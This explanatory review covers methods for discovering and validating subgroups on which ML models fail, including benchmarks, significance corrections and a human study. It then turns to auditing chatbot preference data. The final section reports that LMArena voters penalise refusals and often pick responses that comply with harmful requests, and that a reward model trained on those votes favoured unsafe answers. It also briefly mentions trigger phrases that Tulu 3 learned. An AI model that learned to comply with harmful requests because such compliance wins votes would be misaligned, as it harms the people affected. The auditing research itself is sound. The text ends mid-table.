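| Method | Correlated | Rare | Mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 26% | 18% | 29% |
| Spotlight | 32% | 29% | 43% |
| Domino | 36% | 53% | 52% |
| Manifold compactness (MCSD) | 47% | 61% | 61% |

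In this comparison, Domino did worst on correlated subgroups, although Eyuboglu and colleagues report that rare subgroups were generally the hardest to find. The images may be part of the reason, because the correlated settings all used portraits, while the others used ImageNet photographs of objects and animals.

### What constructed settings leave out

Every subgroup in the benchmark had a name before the test began, so the researchers knew that each one was recognisable. A real failure might involve a combination of features that no label set describes. Every model in the benchmark also has a serious gap, so the benchmark can't measure how often a method reports a convincing but meaningless group when there is no such gap to find.

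The scoring is generous in one way, because it counts only the returned group that best matches the known subgroup. A method that returns five groups gets full credit if one of them is right, but a user would have to work out which one.

The scoring is also too strict in one respect, because a trained model may fail on subgroups that nobody labelled, and a method that finds one of those gets no credit. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore ran a second set of tests with simulated predictions. For photographs, the simulated predictions were right 40% of the time inside the known subgroup and 75% of the time elsewhere, with the other errors spread at random. Methods often scored higher on these tests, partly because there was probably no other failing subgroup to find.

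Most of the evidence also concerns images. *BehaviorBox* (2025), a paper on comparing language models, notes that researchers had applied these methods mainly to image classification, and to only a few narrow language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive.

In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to build a more realistic test from the mistakes of real object detectors. Three experienced researchers studied the mistakes five models made on about 12,000 images and defined 42 kinds of failure. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching individual mistakes to these definitions. The team replaced a prediction with the correct answer whenever the mistake fitted none of the 42 kinds. This makes the scoring clear, but it removes the unexplained errors that a real user would have to sort through.

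Their own discovery method starts with descriptions, which reverses the usual order. A language model suggests possible causes of failure, such as "bicycle lying on the ground". A second model, which can read images, scores how well each object fits the description, and the program keeps the description if errors become more common as the score rises. On the detection tasks, the method's precision-at-10 was 73%, compared with 63% for the best alternative.

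### Newer methods

Yu and colleagues wanted to measure whether a group is recognisable without using subgroup labels. They link each item to its nearest neighbours in an embedding and count the links that stay inside the group:

compactness = links between members of the group / number of members

If each x-ray has ten links and, on average, seven of them lead to other members, the compactness is 7. Their method, MCSD, gives every item a weight w between 0 and 1 and looks for the weights that maximise

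Σ wᵢ × lossᵢ + λ × Σ wᵢ × wⱼ × linkᵢⱼ

while keeping the total weight below a chosen share of the dataset. The first term favours items the model gets wrong, the second favours items that are close together, and λ sets the balance between them. Because the method needs only the model's loss, it also works for tasks other than classification.

MCSD had the highest compactness in every comparison, as expected, since it maximises compactness. The precision figures in the table above are better evidence because they use subgroup labels that MCSD was not given when it formed its groups. In a separate test on blond people, a sample of MCSD's group showed only men, while Domino's group was a little over half men.

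On chest x-rays of healthy patients, MCSD returned a group of side views on which a model was 63% accurate, compared with 91% for all healthy patients. The model may be more accurate on side views in general, because MCSD searches for difficult images. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, a different model, which detected enlarged hearts in an extended version of the same collection, was 87% accurate on both front and side views.

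*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) audits a different kind of model, the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts a list of named features, such as a bird's size and wing colour, and then chooses a class from those features alone. CB-SLICE takes only the items that the model got wrong, finds the features that most affect the answer and clusters the items by the model's scores for those features. The same features also describe each cluster.

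Konforti and colleagues compared methods on four datasets with known subgroups. In each cell of the table, the first figure is precision-at-10 and the second is the share of the whole matched group that belonged to the known subgroup:

| Method | Birds | Portraits | Cats and dogs | Sums of two digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 11% / 3% | 17% / 13% | 21% / 16% | 5% / 8% |
| GEORGE | 22% / 13% | 49% / 17% | 83% / 69% | 17% / 9% |
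| Domino | 72% / 17% | 63% / 45% | 70% / 51% | 44% / 20% |
| CB-SLICE | 78% / 70% | 92% / 66% | 82% / 76% | 95% / 90% |

On the bird images, about seven of Domino's top ten images were from the right subgroup, but 83% of the whole group it found came from outside that subgroup. A user who looked at ten examples would get the right idea about what was causing the errors, but the group's error rate would be a poor estimate of the subgroup's.

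CB-SLICE had two advantages in this comparison. It used only the models' mistakes, while the other methods used correct answers too. Its models had also been trained on labels for features that defined the known subgroups, such as the background behind each bird, so those subgroups were less hidden than they would be in a new dataset. The paper acknowledges that the method depends on a complete and accurate list of features.

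CB-SLICE's descriptions can be more informative than a subgroup's name, such as "land birds on water". A model trained to tell land birds from water birds correctly classified about 80% of land birds on water, so the background alone did not explain its mistakes. CB-SLICE found a group of land birds that the model had wrongly predicted to be medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset were water birds, so the wrong size and the watery background together led to the wrong class.

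CAPRA, the method in *Beyond Metadata*, also starts from a list of named attributes, such as age group, sex and image quality. Programs estimate these from each image, and a small set of images with complete records helps correct the estimated probabilities. A hospital can then check the model's accuracy by estimated age or image quality even if its records lack that information. On retinal photographs, having records for just 2–5% of the images gave most of the benefit.

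The researchers compared CAPRA's groups with the recorded attribute behind the largest performance gap in each dataset. The groups matched the attribute for 83% of retinal photographs and 82% of skin images, while two clustering methods reached at most 38%. On chest x-rays, CAPRA reached 71%, below the 84% reached by a method that clusters maps of the image areas that influenced the model. CAPRA should do well on this measure because its programs learned to predict those attributes. It can't find a problem with pacemakers if they aren't among the attributes its programs learned to predict.

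CAPRA's groups also helped with retraining. Adding them to five existing training methods on three datasets raised accuracy on the worst group in 14 of 15 cases. In the other case, accuracy on the worst group fell from 77.7% to 74.5% for the method that had done best on chest x-rays without CAPRA's groups.

### Do embeddings discard the cause of the failure?

In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) question the first step of the recipe. They point out that training teaches networks to ignore differences that don't affect the diagnosis, such as a scanner's noise or sharpness. If those differences sometimes cause errors anyway, the embeddings may contain too little information about them for clustering to find the affected images.

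Their program therefore clusters x-rays whose frequency profiles have a similar shape, without using an embedding. A profile shows how strong an image's signal is from low frequencies, which capture broad shapes, to high frequencies, which capture fine detail. A blurred image has little signal at high frequencies, and a noisy one has a lot.

AUC varied more across the clusters than across random groups with the same sizes and label balance, sometimes nearly twice as much. For fluid around the lungs, for example, the model had an AUC of 0.835 on x-rays from a hospital it had not trained on. The AUC ranged from 0.824 to 0.863 across groups based on age, sex and view, but was 0.645 in the worst group the new method found.

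That worst group may not be a subgroup in the usual sense. The program pools all clusters of fewer than ten images as outliers, and according to the paper, the outliers in this test have the same AUC as the worst group, 0.645. The group therefore seems to be a mixture of images with unusual profiles, which meets the first demand but perhaps not the second. It could still be useful to a hospital that wants to send unusual images to a radiologist.

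The study also didn't compare its method with Domino or any other method that groups embeddings, so it doesn't show that those methods would have missed the same images. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* found that embeddings retain some differences in how an x-ray was taken. Its groups were more strongly associated with the view and the direction of the beam than with any facts about the patients. But these differences are obvious in the images, while differences in noise and sharpness can be subtle.

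Sohoni and colleagues' argument suggests a limit to the objection. If scanner noise makes a model less accurate, it must change the features the model uses to compute its answer, so those features contain information about the noise. That information could still be hard to find, because the change may be tiny compared with the differences between front and side views. A clustering program would then group the images by view.

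### The embedding, the size of the subgroup and the number of groups

In Eyuboglu and colleagues' experiments on photographs with real trained models, CLIP and another general-purpose embedding, BiT, did about equally well. Both beat the audited model's own features by nearly 15 percentage points in precision-at-10. Their advantage was much smaller for correlated subgroups, which fits the earlier success of k-means with chest drains.

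The best embedding for clustering depends on the dataset. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered portraits using BiT embeddings instead of the model's own features, the precision of the cluster of blond men rose from 14% to 93%. Accuracy on blond men after retraining rose from 53.7% to 87.3%, close to the 89.3% they reached with the true subgroup labels. On their other three datasets, the model's own features worked better.

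Different embeddings can also reveal different subgroups in the same data. With CLIP, none of the 15 groups in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* was linked to other lung diseases. With a version of CLIP trained on biomedical images and text, four groups were, and another consisted of older patients, but the link with body-mass index found with CLIP disappeared. Running a discovery method with two or three embeddings is therefore a fairly easy way to find more subgroups.

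Small subgroups are hard to find with any embedding. After shortening the embeddings to 128 numbers, Domino describes each group by the average and spread of each number, so it would have to estimate 256 values from ten images of hairline cracks. Sohoni and colleagues saw k-means and ordinary mixture models miss small clusters, even ones that were well separated from the rest of the data. Some methods also set a minimum group size. In the Domino benchmark, Spotlight's groups had to contain at least 2% of the data, so a subgroup that made up 0.5% of the data could fill at most a quarter of a group.

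Dividing the data into more groups makes it easier to separate a small subgroup, but also splits large ones. GEORGE often divided the benign lesions without a patch into several clusters, so the best single cluster had a recall of only 59%. Combining those clusters raised recall to over 97%. More groups also produce more false alarms. If a model is 90% accurate on every kind of image and a program divides 1,000 images at random into 25 groups of 40, the model's accuracy on the worst group will typically be around 80%.

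GEORGE chooses the number of clusters with the silhouette score, which compares an item's average distance to its own cluster (a) with its average distance to the nearest other cluster (b):

silhouette = (b − a) / the larger of a and b

An item scores near 1 if it clearly belongs in its cluster and near 0 if it lies between two clusters. GEORGE picks the number of clusters with the best scores, then splits the clusters further to look for small ones and discards splits that seem spurious. Konforti and colleagues instead add groups until the fit stops improving. On their digit sums, the fit stopped improving at between five and ten groups, the same range in which the method's precision levelled off. They report this check for only one dataset, and its subgroups were unusually clear.

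## Testing whether a discovered subgroup is real

Subgroup discovery methods return the groups on which a model seems to do worst. The model's true performance on these groups is usually better than measured, because chance affects which group ranks worst and many methods choose a group's members partly because the model got them wrong.

### The worst of 40 meaningless groups

Suppose a model is 90% accurate on every kind of image, and a program divides 1,000 images at random into 40 groups of 25. The average group contains 2.5 errors, but some contain more by chance. The probability that a particular group has at least six errors, which means an accuracy of 76% or worse, is

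1 − Σ (k = 0 to 5) C(25, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.033

where C(25, k) is the number of ways to pick k images out of 25. The probability that at least one of the 40 groups does this badly is

1 − (1 − 0.033)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.74

So about three times in four, the program can report a group of 25 images on which accuracy is at least 14 percentage points below the model's true accuracy, even though there is no real subgroup to find. Someone who looks through those images may well notice something that many of them share.

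A high error rate is much less likely to arise by chance in a larger group, but some programs consider a huge number of small groups. HiBug2 (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) has a language model tag each image with attributes such as lighting or pose, then examines combinations of tags that cover at least ten images. If a model is 90% accurate everywhere, a group of ten has a 7% chance of containing three or more errors. Among 1,000 meaningless combinations of that size, about 70 would have an accuracy of 70% or lower.

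Larger groups don't help with the second problem. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that is 90% accurate on photographs of zebras with people. A discovery method could return only the 10% that the model got wrong. Those images would all fit the description "zebras with people", and the model's accuracy on them would be 0%.

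### Checking a group on new items

Both problems have the same remedy, which is to test the description on items that played no part in finding the group:

1. Describe the group in words, clearly enough that another person could decide whether a new item belongs.
2. Collect new items that fit the description, without looking at the model's predictions.
3. Compare the model's accuracy on these items with its accuracy on the whole class.
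4. Correct for the number of descriptions tested.

The second step can take the most work, since random samples contain few items from a rare subgroup. A program can reduce this work by choosing which items to ask reviewers about. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) tried this on groups of toxic comments. For several groups, their program identified the members fairly accurately after learning whether only 2–10% of the available comments belonged to the group.

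The last step matters because a test with a 5% false-alarm rate will pass about two of 40 meaningless groups. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of 40 groups needs a p-value (the probability of a result at least this bad by chance) below 0.00125. If the model is 90% accurate on the class and each group has 25 new items, a group passes only if the model gets at least nine of them wrong.

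A team can detect a real subgroup more easily if it first uses the old data to pick the five most promising groups, then tests only those on new items. The significance cutoff is then 0.05/5 = 0.01, and seven errors are enough to meet it.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with q/40, the second with 2q/40 and so on, where q is the share of false findings the team will tolerate on average. It then accepts every group up to the last one whose p-value is within its limit.

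A difference found in one part of a dataset can shrink sharply on new data. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) looked for properties of questions that predicted errors by Claude Haiku 4.5 on LongBench v2, a test of reading long documents. In the first part of the data, 20 of 34 properties were linked to a difference of at least 10 percentage points in the error rate. Only one of these differences was clearly larger than those that appeared when the researchers randomly shuffled the properties. The model's error rate was 36 points lower on questions with that property, a high density of phrases such as names. On the held-out questions, the difference was 5 points.

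They also shuffled the errors, so that no real pattern remained, to measure how often such checks raise false alarms. Using Benjamini–Hochberg with q = 10%, they found at least one pattern in about 5–7% of trials. Requiring a difference of at least 10 points in the same direction on held-back items reduced this to about 1.5%.

But with small samples, checks like these also miss most real subgroups. In simulations with 115 to 160 items, Repantis and colleagues' procedure confirmed a real difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time. The confirmation rate reached 80% only when the difference was about 36 points or more. A subgroup that fails the check may still be real, especially if it is small.

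### Fifteen people and 60 groups

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested whether discovered groups help people reach correct conclusions about a model. They trained a model to recognise objects in photographs from COCO and chose five classes: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. All the errors were cases where the model missed the object in the photograph.

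For each class, the researchers produced four groups with Domino and four with PlaneSpot, which clusters images using a two-dimensional map of the model's features together with the model's confidence. As a baseline, they made four groups of randomly chosen model errors per class. Across the five classes, this gave 40 discovered groups and 20 random ones.

The participants were 15 computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each saw 12 groups, four from each method, without knowing which method had produced them. For each group, they looked at 20 photographs with the model's errors marked, wrote one hypothesis describing where the model does badly, and selected the photographs that fitted it. This produced 180 hypotheses, three for each group.

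To check a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to rank photographs by how well they matched the description. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that fitted it. They compared the model's accuracy on these with its accuracy on the 100 photographs that best matched a plain phrase such as "a photo of broccoli". A hypothesis counted as correct if the model was at least 20 percentage points less accurate on the described group. They found at least 15 matching photographs for 136 of the 180 hypotheses and excluded the other 44.

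The table shows the share of correct hypotheses under this check and two variations. The first variation compared the group with the whole class. The second did the same, but looked for photographs that matched the description much better than they matched the plain phrase:

| Photographs shown | Main check | Compared with whole class | Different search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
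| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |

The percentages in the main check correspond to 18 of 51 hypotheses for random errors, 20 of 41 for PlaneSpot and 32 of 44 for Domino. An analysis of variance, followed by Tukey tests for each pair of methods, found that Domino was significantly better than random errors (p = 0.0007) but PlaneSpot was not (p = 0.38). The difference between Domino and PlaneSpot was not quite significant (p = 0.06). Domino also outperformed random errors at every required gap from 10 to 40 points, while PlaneSpot did so only at 30.

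The tests treated all the hypotheses as independent, but three people saw each group and each person wrote 12 descriptions, so the p-values are probably too small. Still, the three methods ranked in the same order in every check, so Domino's advantage over random errors seems fairly solid.

The percentages are much less certain because they depend on how the researchers collected the photographs. CLIP tends to pick typical, unobstructed views, which are easier for the model. The model recognised 88% of the 100 most typical photographs of broccoli but 58% of all broccoli photographs. If a description of broccoli retrieved an average selection of photographs, the main check would therefore show a 30-point gap and count the hypothesis as correct. Comparing typical photographs of a group with the whole class makes the gap look too small.

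The photographs also seem to have come from the same test set that Domino and PlaneSpot had searched, so the check may have counted some of the original errors again. The verdicts on individual subgroups are imprecise. If the model is 70% accurate on 40 photographs from a subgroup and 88% accurate on the 100 used for comparison, the gap is 18 points, with a margin of error of about 16 points.

### Groups that fit a description, and people who disagree

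Participants found the discovered groups easier to describe than random groups of errors. On average, their description fitted about 13 of the 20 photographs in a discovered group and about 9 in a random one. People may naturally trust a description more when it fits nearly the whole group.

Among the discovered groups, the number of photographs that fitted a description had almost no correlation with whether the hypothesis was correct (0.06, p = 0.60). When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% overall. This is partly because, as in the zebra example, the program can pick out the errors from a kind of image that the model usually gets right, and the resulting group can still fit a description perfectly.

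People also drew different conclusions from the same photographs. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 10 of the 40 discovered groups. For example, they agreed that one group showed broccoli on pizza. For 12 groups, all three descriptions were different. Actual disagreement may be higher, because the researchers treated two descriptions as equivalent if either of two annotators thought they were.

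To use this disagreement, a team could have several people describe each group separately and then test all the descriptions. But each extra description adds a test, which makes the correction in step 4 stricter.

### What the random errors suggest about human review

The random-error condition is the study's closest equivalent to unaided human review. Its 35% result suggests that people can learn something from 20 random mistakes, but that most of their explanations will be wrong. A radiologist who reviews a model's errors should therefore treat a pattern as a hypothesis until labels for the suspected subgroup confirm it, as such labels did for chest drains.

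But the comparison probably underestimates how well a careful human audit would work. The students had to write one description for each random sample, even if they saw no pattern. An expert could look at all the errors, group them, compare them with correct predictions and decline to draw a conclusion. The study also didn't test how well people could guess the model's weaknesses without seeing any errors. Some of those guesses, such as "broccoli partly hidden by other food", might be correct.

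Everyday photographs are also an easy test in one respect, because anyone can recognise a giraffe or a pizza. Students would probably struggle to describe a group of x-rays, though radiologists might do better than the students did with photographs. Another limitation is that the researchers left out 44 hypotheses, at least 35 of them from the discovered groups. Many of these probably described rare kinds of image, which are often the most important ones for an audit to find.

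Several participants wanted to look up more photographs to test their ideas. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that allows this. The user types a description, the tool finds matching images in a collection of five billion, and the user marks whether the model handled them correctly. The tool then looks for images similar to the failures. In a study of 40 people, 12 found at least two distinct weaknesses within 20 minutes, compared with one person when the tool searched by description alone.

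The groups that people found this way had failure rates two to three times as high as those of the groups Domino found. But searching near earlier failures brings back the selection problem, so measuring how common a failure is requires a separate set of images that the tool did not choose this way.

### When language models write the descriptions

More recent work often has a language model describe the groups. *BehaviorBox* uses one model twice, first to name a group of words in context and then to check that the name fits the examples. The researchers still had to rewrite or discard some names by hand. Johnson and colleagues found that this kind of check is a poor guide to whether a hypothesis is correct.

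In *VISLIX*, Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025) gave six experts in driver-assistance systems a tool that groups an object detector's mistakes and explains them in words. The experts mostly found it useful, but some explanations were wrong. For one group, the tool reported that the detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of a dog. More likely, the detector made these mistakes because towels and pillows hid part of the dog.

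One expert suspected that snow caused problems for a car detector and searched for "Car in the snow weather". The detector had a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27 on the resulting group, but these low scores don't properly test the suspicion, because the search covered only the detector's mistakes. The expert chose 13 of them, and the tool then added correct detections that looked similar, apparently only three. A proper test would have started with all the photographs of cars in snow, including those in which the detector made no mistakes.

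*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can use machine-written descriptions of a model's strengths and weaknesses to predict its errors. Twenty people judged whether they would trust GPT-3.5, an older language model, with each of 20 exam questions. They then read the descriptions and judged the same questions again. Eighteen became better at predicting the model's errors. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement might have come from seeing the questions twice.

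The effect varied a lot by subject. People's accuracy rose from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because they applied descriptions to questions the descriptions didn't fit. A true description can therefore still mislead people if it's unclear which questions it covers.

The same study tested whether programs could find weaknesses the researchers already knew about, such as particular topics in school mathematics. Giving a language model all the errors and asking what they had in common worked better than an established clustering method in five of seven settings. This is similar to having a person read through the errors without a discovery method, except that the language model can read all of them at once.

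### A hard subgroup or a cluster of wrong labels

A group can pass the check on new items even if the model handles it well. Suppose the annotators labelled every donkey "horse", but the model learned from other data and recognises donkeys. Its predictions will disagree with the labels on the original donkeys and on any new donkeys the same annotators labelled. The new items therefore need new labels from reviewers who can't see the old labels or the model's predictions.

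Take 100 x-rays labelled "fracture", of which the model calls 60 fractures and 40 healthy. Its accuracy on the group is 60%, compared with 90% for the whole class. The table shows two possible results of relabelling all 100:

| | Mostly wrong labels | Hard subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels among the 40 the model called healthy | 34 | 2 |
| Wrong labels among the 60 it called fractures | 2 | 2 |
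| Model's accuracy on the new labels | 92% | 60% |

In the first case, the model was mostly right and the labels were wrong. In the second, the model does miss these fractures. Reviewers should check both rows, because correcting just the 40 disagreements can raise the model's measured performance but not lower it. If the reviewers often disagree with each other, the items are ambiguous, and neither explanation is quite right.

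Looking at the examples in a group can sometimes settle whether the group is real. In Yan and colleagues' study, one expert noticed trucks labelled as cars in a group of errors involving buses. Another suspected that many of a chair detector's false alarms came from inconsistent labels for couches.

A group can also be both hard to recognise and often mislabelled, as worn joints were in the bone and joint x-rays that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied.

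Even if all the test labels are right, a real weakness can come from wrong training labels, as in the mislabelled settings of the Domino benchmark. The team should check the training labels for the same kind of item, correct them and retrain. If accuracy recovers, the labels were the cause. If it doesn't, the items may be difficult or too rare in the training data.

A test that takes less work is to reverse the suspicious labels without reviewing them. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) reports this test on pairs of chatbot responses, where each label records which response people preferred. Training on the most difficult pairs made the model worse, so the researchers reversed the labels of the hardest 40%. This didn't help, which suggests that most of those labels were not wrong, though a smaller number could have been. If a fifth had been wrong, reversing all of them would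 have corrected that fifth and made the rest wrong.

Researchers have also tried to identify mislabelled items from how a model's predictions change during training, but they disagree about which patterns indicate an error. According to *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026), predictions for mislabelled images mostly disagree with the label throughout training, while those for hard but correctly labelled images are mixed. *D2ACE* (2026) relies on nearly the opposite pattern, in which predictions for mislabelled items keep changing and those for hard items stay wrong for long periods. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) instead uses the trend in the gaps between the model's confidence in different labels. These signals may help reviewers decide which items to check first, but they can't replace the review.

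For some subgroups, even expert review may not be enough. A hairline crack can be so faint that a radiologist misses it, as the model did, and changes a correct label to a wrong one. To catch such errors, the team needs evidence from outside the image, such as a later scan of the same wrist.

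## Finding hidden patterns in the data that trains language models

In the last stage of training a chatbot, developers usually use preference data, where each item has a prompt, two responses and a label recording which response someone chose. If the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, a label that favours "Sydney" is an error. But many prompts ask for something like a wedding speech, where one reader wants jokes and another doesn't, so there is often no error to find. An auditor can still ask what a model will learn from thousands of these choices.

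### How often people disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four judgements each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. Preferences diverged on about 39% of the MultiPref pairs. Agreement, measured by a weighted version of Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance level), was only 0.27 for MultiPref, compared with 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

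Training annotators doesn't remove the problem. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared specially trained annotators with people hired from the general public on 209 pairs. The two groups made the same choice 77% of the time, excluding ties.

Some labels may not reflect a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that people often answer survey questions without holding an opinion. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. Removing the same number of annotators at random might also have changed some of those verdicts, since a majority based on fewer votes is less stable.

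### Turning pairs of responses into features

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find out which qualities people favor when they choose between two responses, without deciding in advance what to look for. The method first converts each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers. Subtracting response B's embedding from response A's mostly cancels what the two have in common, such as the topic, and leaves their differences.

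A sparse autoencoder then simplifies this list. It is a small network with two parts. The encoder rewrites the 1,536 numbers as 32 features, of which only about four are non-zero for a typical pair, and the decoder tries to rebuild the original list from them. Training minimises the rebuilding error:

error = ‖d − decoder(encoder(d))‖²

where d is the difference between the two embeddings. With so few features available for each pair, the network does best if each feature captures a common kind of difference. A pair might score +2.1 on a feature for refusing the request and −0.8 on one for bullet points. That would mean that response A refuses more clearly and response B uses more bullet points.

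The autoencoder doesn't use the labels, so its features show which preferences a model could learn from the response pairs. If both responses to every prompt are equally polite, a model can't learn from the dataset that people prefer politeness. A developer can check this before paying people to choose between the responses.

The features have no names at first. For each one, the researchers gave GPT-5 five pairs with very high values for that feature and asked what distinguished the two responses. They repeated this with different pairs to get five candidate descriptions. GPT-5 mini then read 300 other pairs and judged which response fitted each description better. The researchers kept the description whose judgements correlated best with the feature's values, and dropped the feature if that correlation was not statistically significant.

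In a longer version of the paper, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) report that about 20 of the 32 features passed this test in an average dataset. The average correlation was 0.33, so a description is only a rough guide to what a feature measures. The autoencoder still did much better than two simpler ways of splitting up the embeddings, which produced about 13 and 5 usable features.

Sparse autoencoders also work on datasets without preferences. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used them to compare collections of text. They found bigger differences than language models did, at between an eighth and half of the cost. They also helped find "trigger" phrases that the model Tulu 3 had learned from its training data.

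### From a coefficient to a win rate

The last step estimates how each feature is related to people's choices. Movva and colleagues fit a logistic regression:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + β × D + γ × length difference)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), and D is 1 if the feature is stronger in response A and 0 if it is stronger in response B. The regression leaves out pairs in which the feature is zero. The length term matters because people often prefer longer answers. Without it, a dislike of refusals might only reflect the fact that refusals tend to be short.

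On LMArena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers and vote for one, refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 percentage points. For two responses of equal length, α = 0.64 and β = −1.28 would produce that figure:

B refuses: σ(0.64) = 65.5% chance that A wins

A refuses: σ(0.64 − 1.28) = σ(−0.64) = 34.5% chance that A wins

change in win rate: 34.5 − 65.5 = −31 points

A response that refuses therefore loses almost twice as often as it wins. The 31 points are the difference between a response's chance of winning when its opponent refuses and its chance when it refuses itself. Compared with an even contest, refusing lowers the chance of winning by about half as much. The published figure is the average of this calculation over the actual differences in length.

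### What people's choices reward

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing most prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions. The table gives some of the features they found in five of the datasets:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | refuses the request | −31 points | 16% |
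| LMArena | uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | helps with a violent or illegal request | −14 points | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points | 23% |
| PRISM | won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points | 20% |
| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | −34 points | 13% |
| Reddit | uses informal language or slang | +7 points | 10% |

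People who labelled Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset tended to reject responses that helped with violent or illegal requests, while LMArena's voters tended to reject refusals. In the LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one response usually declined a sexual or otherwise harmful request, and voters nearly always chose the one that complied. Developers often mix several preference datasets, so a model can be trained on contradictory examples of when to refuse.

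The examples suggest that Community Alignment's annotators disliked advice about sustainability when it was irrelevant to the prompt. One prompt asked for help building a website, and the rejected response started with the environmental impact of web hosting. The annotators probably weren't hostile to environmental advice in general, since about 75% of them described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. But a model trained on their choices might learn to avoid the subject even when someone asks about it.

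An average preference can also hide a group of people who disagree with it. Community Alignment's annotators strongly preferred lists to paragraphs overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs. Adjusting for each annotator's taste on this one feature made predictions slightly more accurate.

### How much the features explain

To test the features, the researchers compared them with a reward model, a language model trained to predict which response people will choose. The table gives the AUC (0.5 for guessing). The last column is the share of the reward model's improvement over guessing that the features retained:

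| Dataset | Reward model | Full embedding difference | Sparse features | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 30% |

The average is 67%, which is impressive for about four active features per pair. But on HH-RLHF the features explain little. About half of the reward model's advantage on that dataset was lost at the embedding stage, before the autoencoder was applied. Movva and colleagues note that text embeddings are unlikely to encode, for example, whether an answer is correct, and an autoencoder cannot recover information missing from its input.

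In a second check, the researchers used 5,000 pairs for which annotators had explained their choice in writing. A language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations mentioned at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive ones. The researchers instructed the model to ignore direction, so praise for a discussion of AI counted as a match for the feature "does not discuss AI". The check therefore supports the claim that the features capture things people care about, but it does not test whether the method gets the direction of their preferences right.

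Three outside researchers also rated 47 of the features that best predicted people's choices and found all 47 clear and 41 helpful. Like descriptions of discovered subgroups, these descriptions can be clear but wrong, so an auditor should test important patterns on fresh data.

The regression finds correlations, so it can't show why people chose as they did. For example, LMArena's voters may dislike the preachy tone of many refusals more than the refusals themselves. This limitation matters less for predicting what a model will learn, because a model can pick up a correlation whether or not it reflects the voters' reasons.

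The list of features also depends on the size of the autoencoder. On Community Alignment, 32 features included 24 distinct patterns with reliable descriptions, while 128 features included 72. The longer list didn't improve predictions on average, but an auditor looking for a rare, harmful pattern might still want it.

### Reversing the unsafe choices

Once a feature has a description, developers can relabel the items where the feature is strongest. Movva and colleagues trained a small reward model on LMArena's votes and tested it on RewardBench 2, which checks whether a reward model picks the best of several responses. The model was right on only 8.9% of the safety questions, compared with 25% for guessing, so it had evidently learned to favour unsafe answers.

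They then reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model. Its accuracy on safety questions rose 37 percentage points to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other questions. That is a large gain from changing a small number of labels, but the model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong.

The same change moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points on the Elo scale that LMArena uses for its chatbot rankings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points.

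The original votes recorded what visitors chose, and another reviewer might well have confirmed them, so they were not label errors in the usual sense. The researchers reversed them because they didn't want a model to learn from those choices, which was a decision about values.

### Reading preference data by hand

HH-RLHF, the dataset the features explained least well, has also had the most thorough manual review. For its "harmless" portion, crowdworkers tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful, then picked the more harmful of two responses. The other response became the preferred one.

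Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read 400 of the preferred conversations to develop three categories, then sorted about 4,200 randomly chosen ones:

| Preferred response | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: refuses, or explains why the request is harmful | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful: repeats the question, misunderstands it or produces nonsense | 44.5% |
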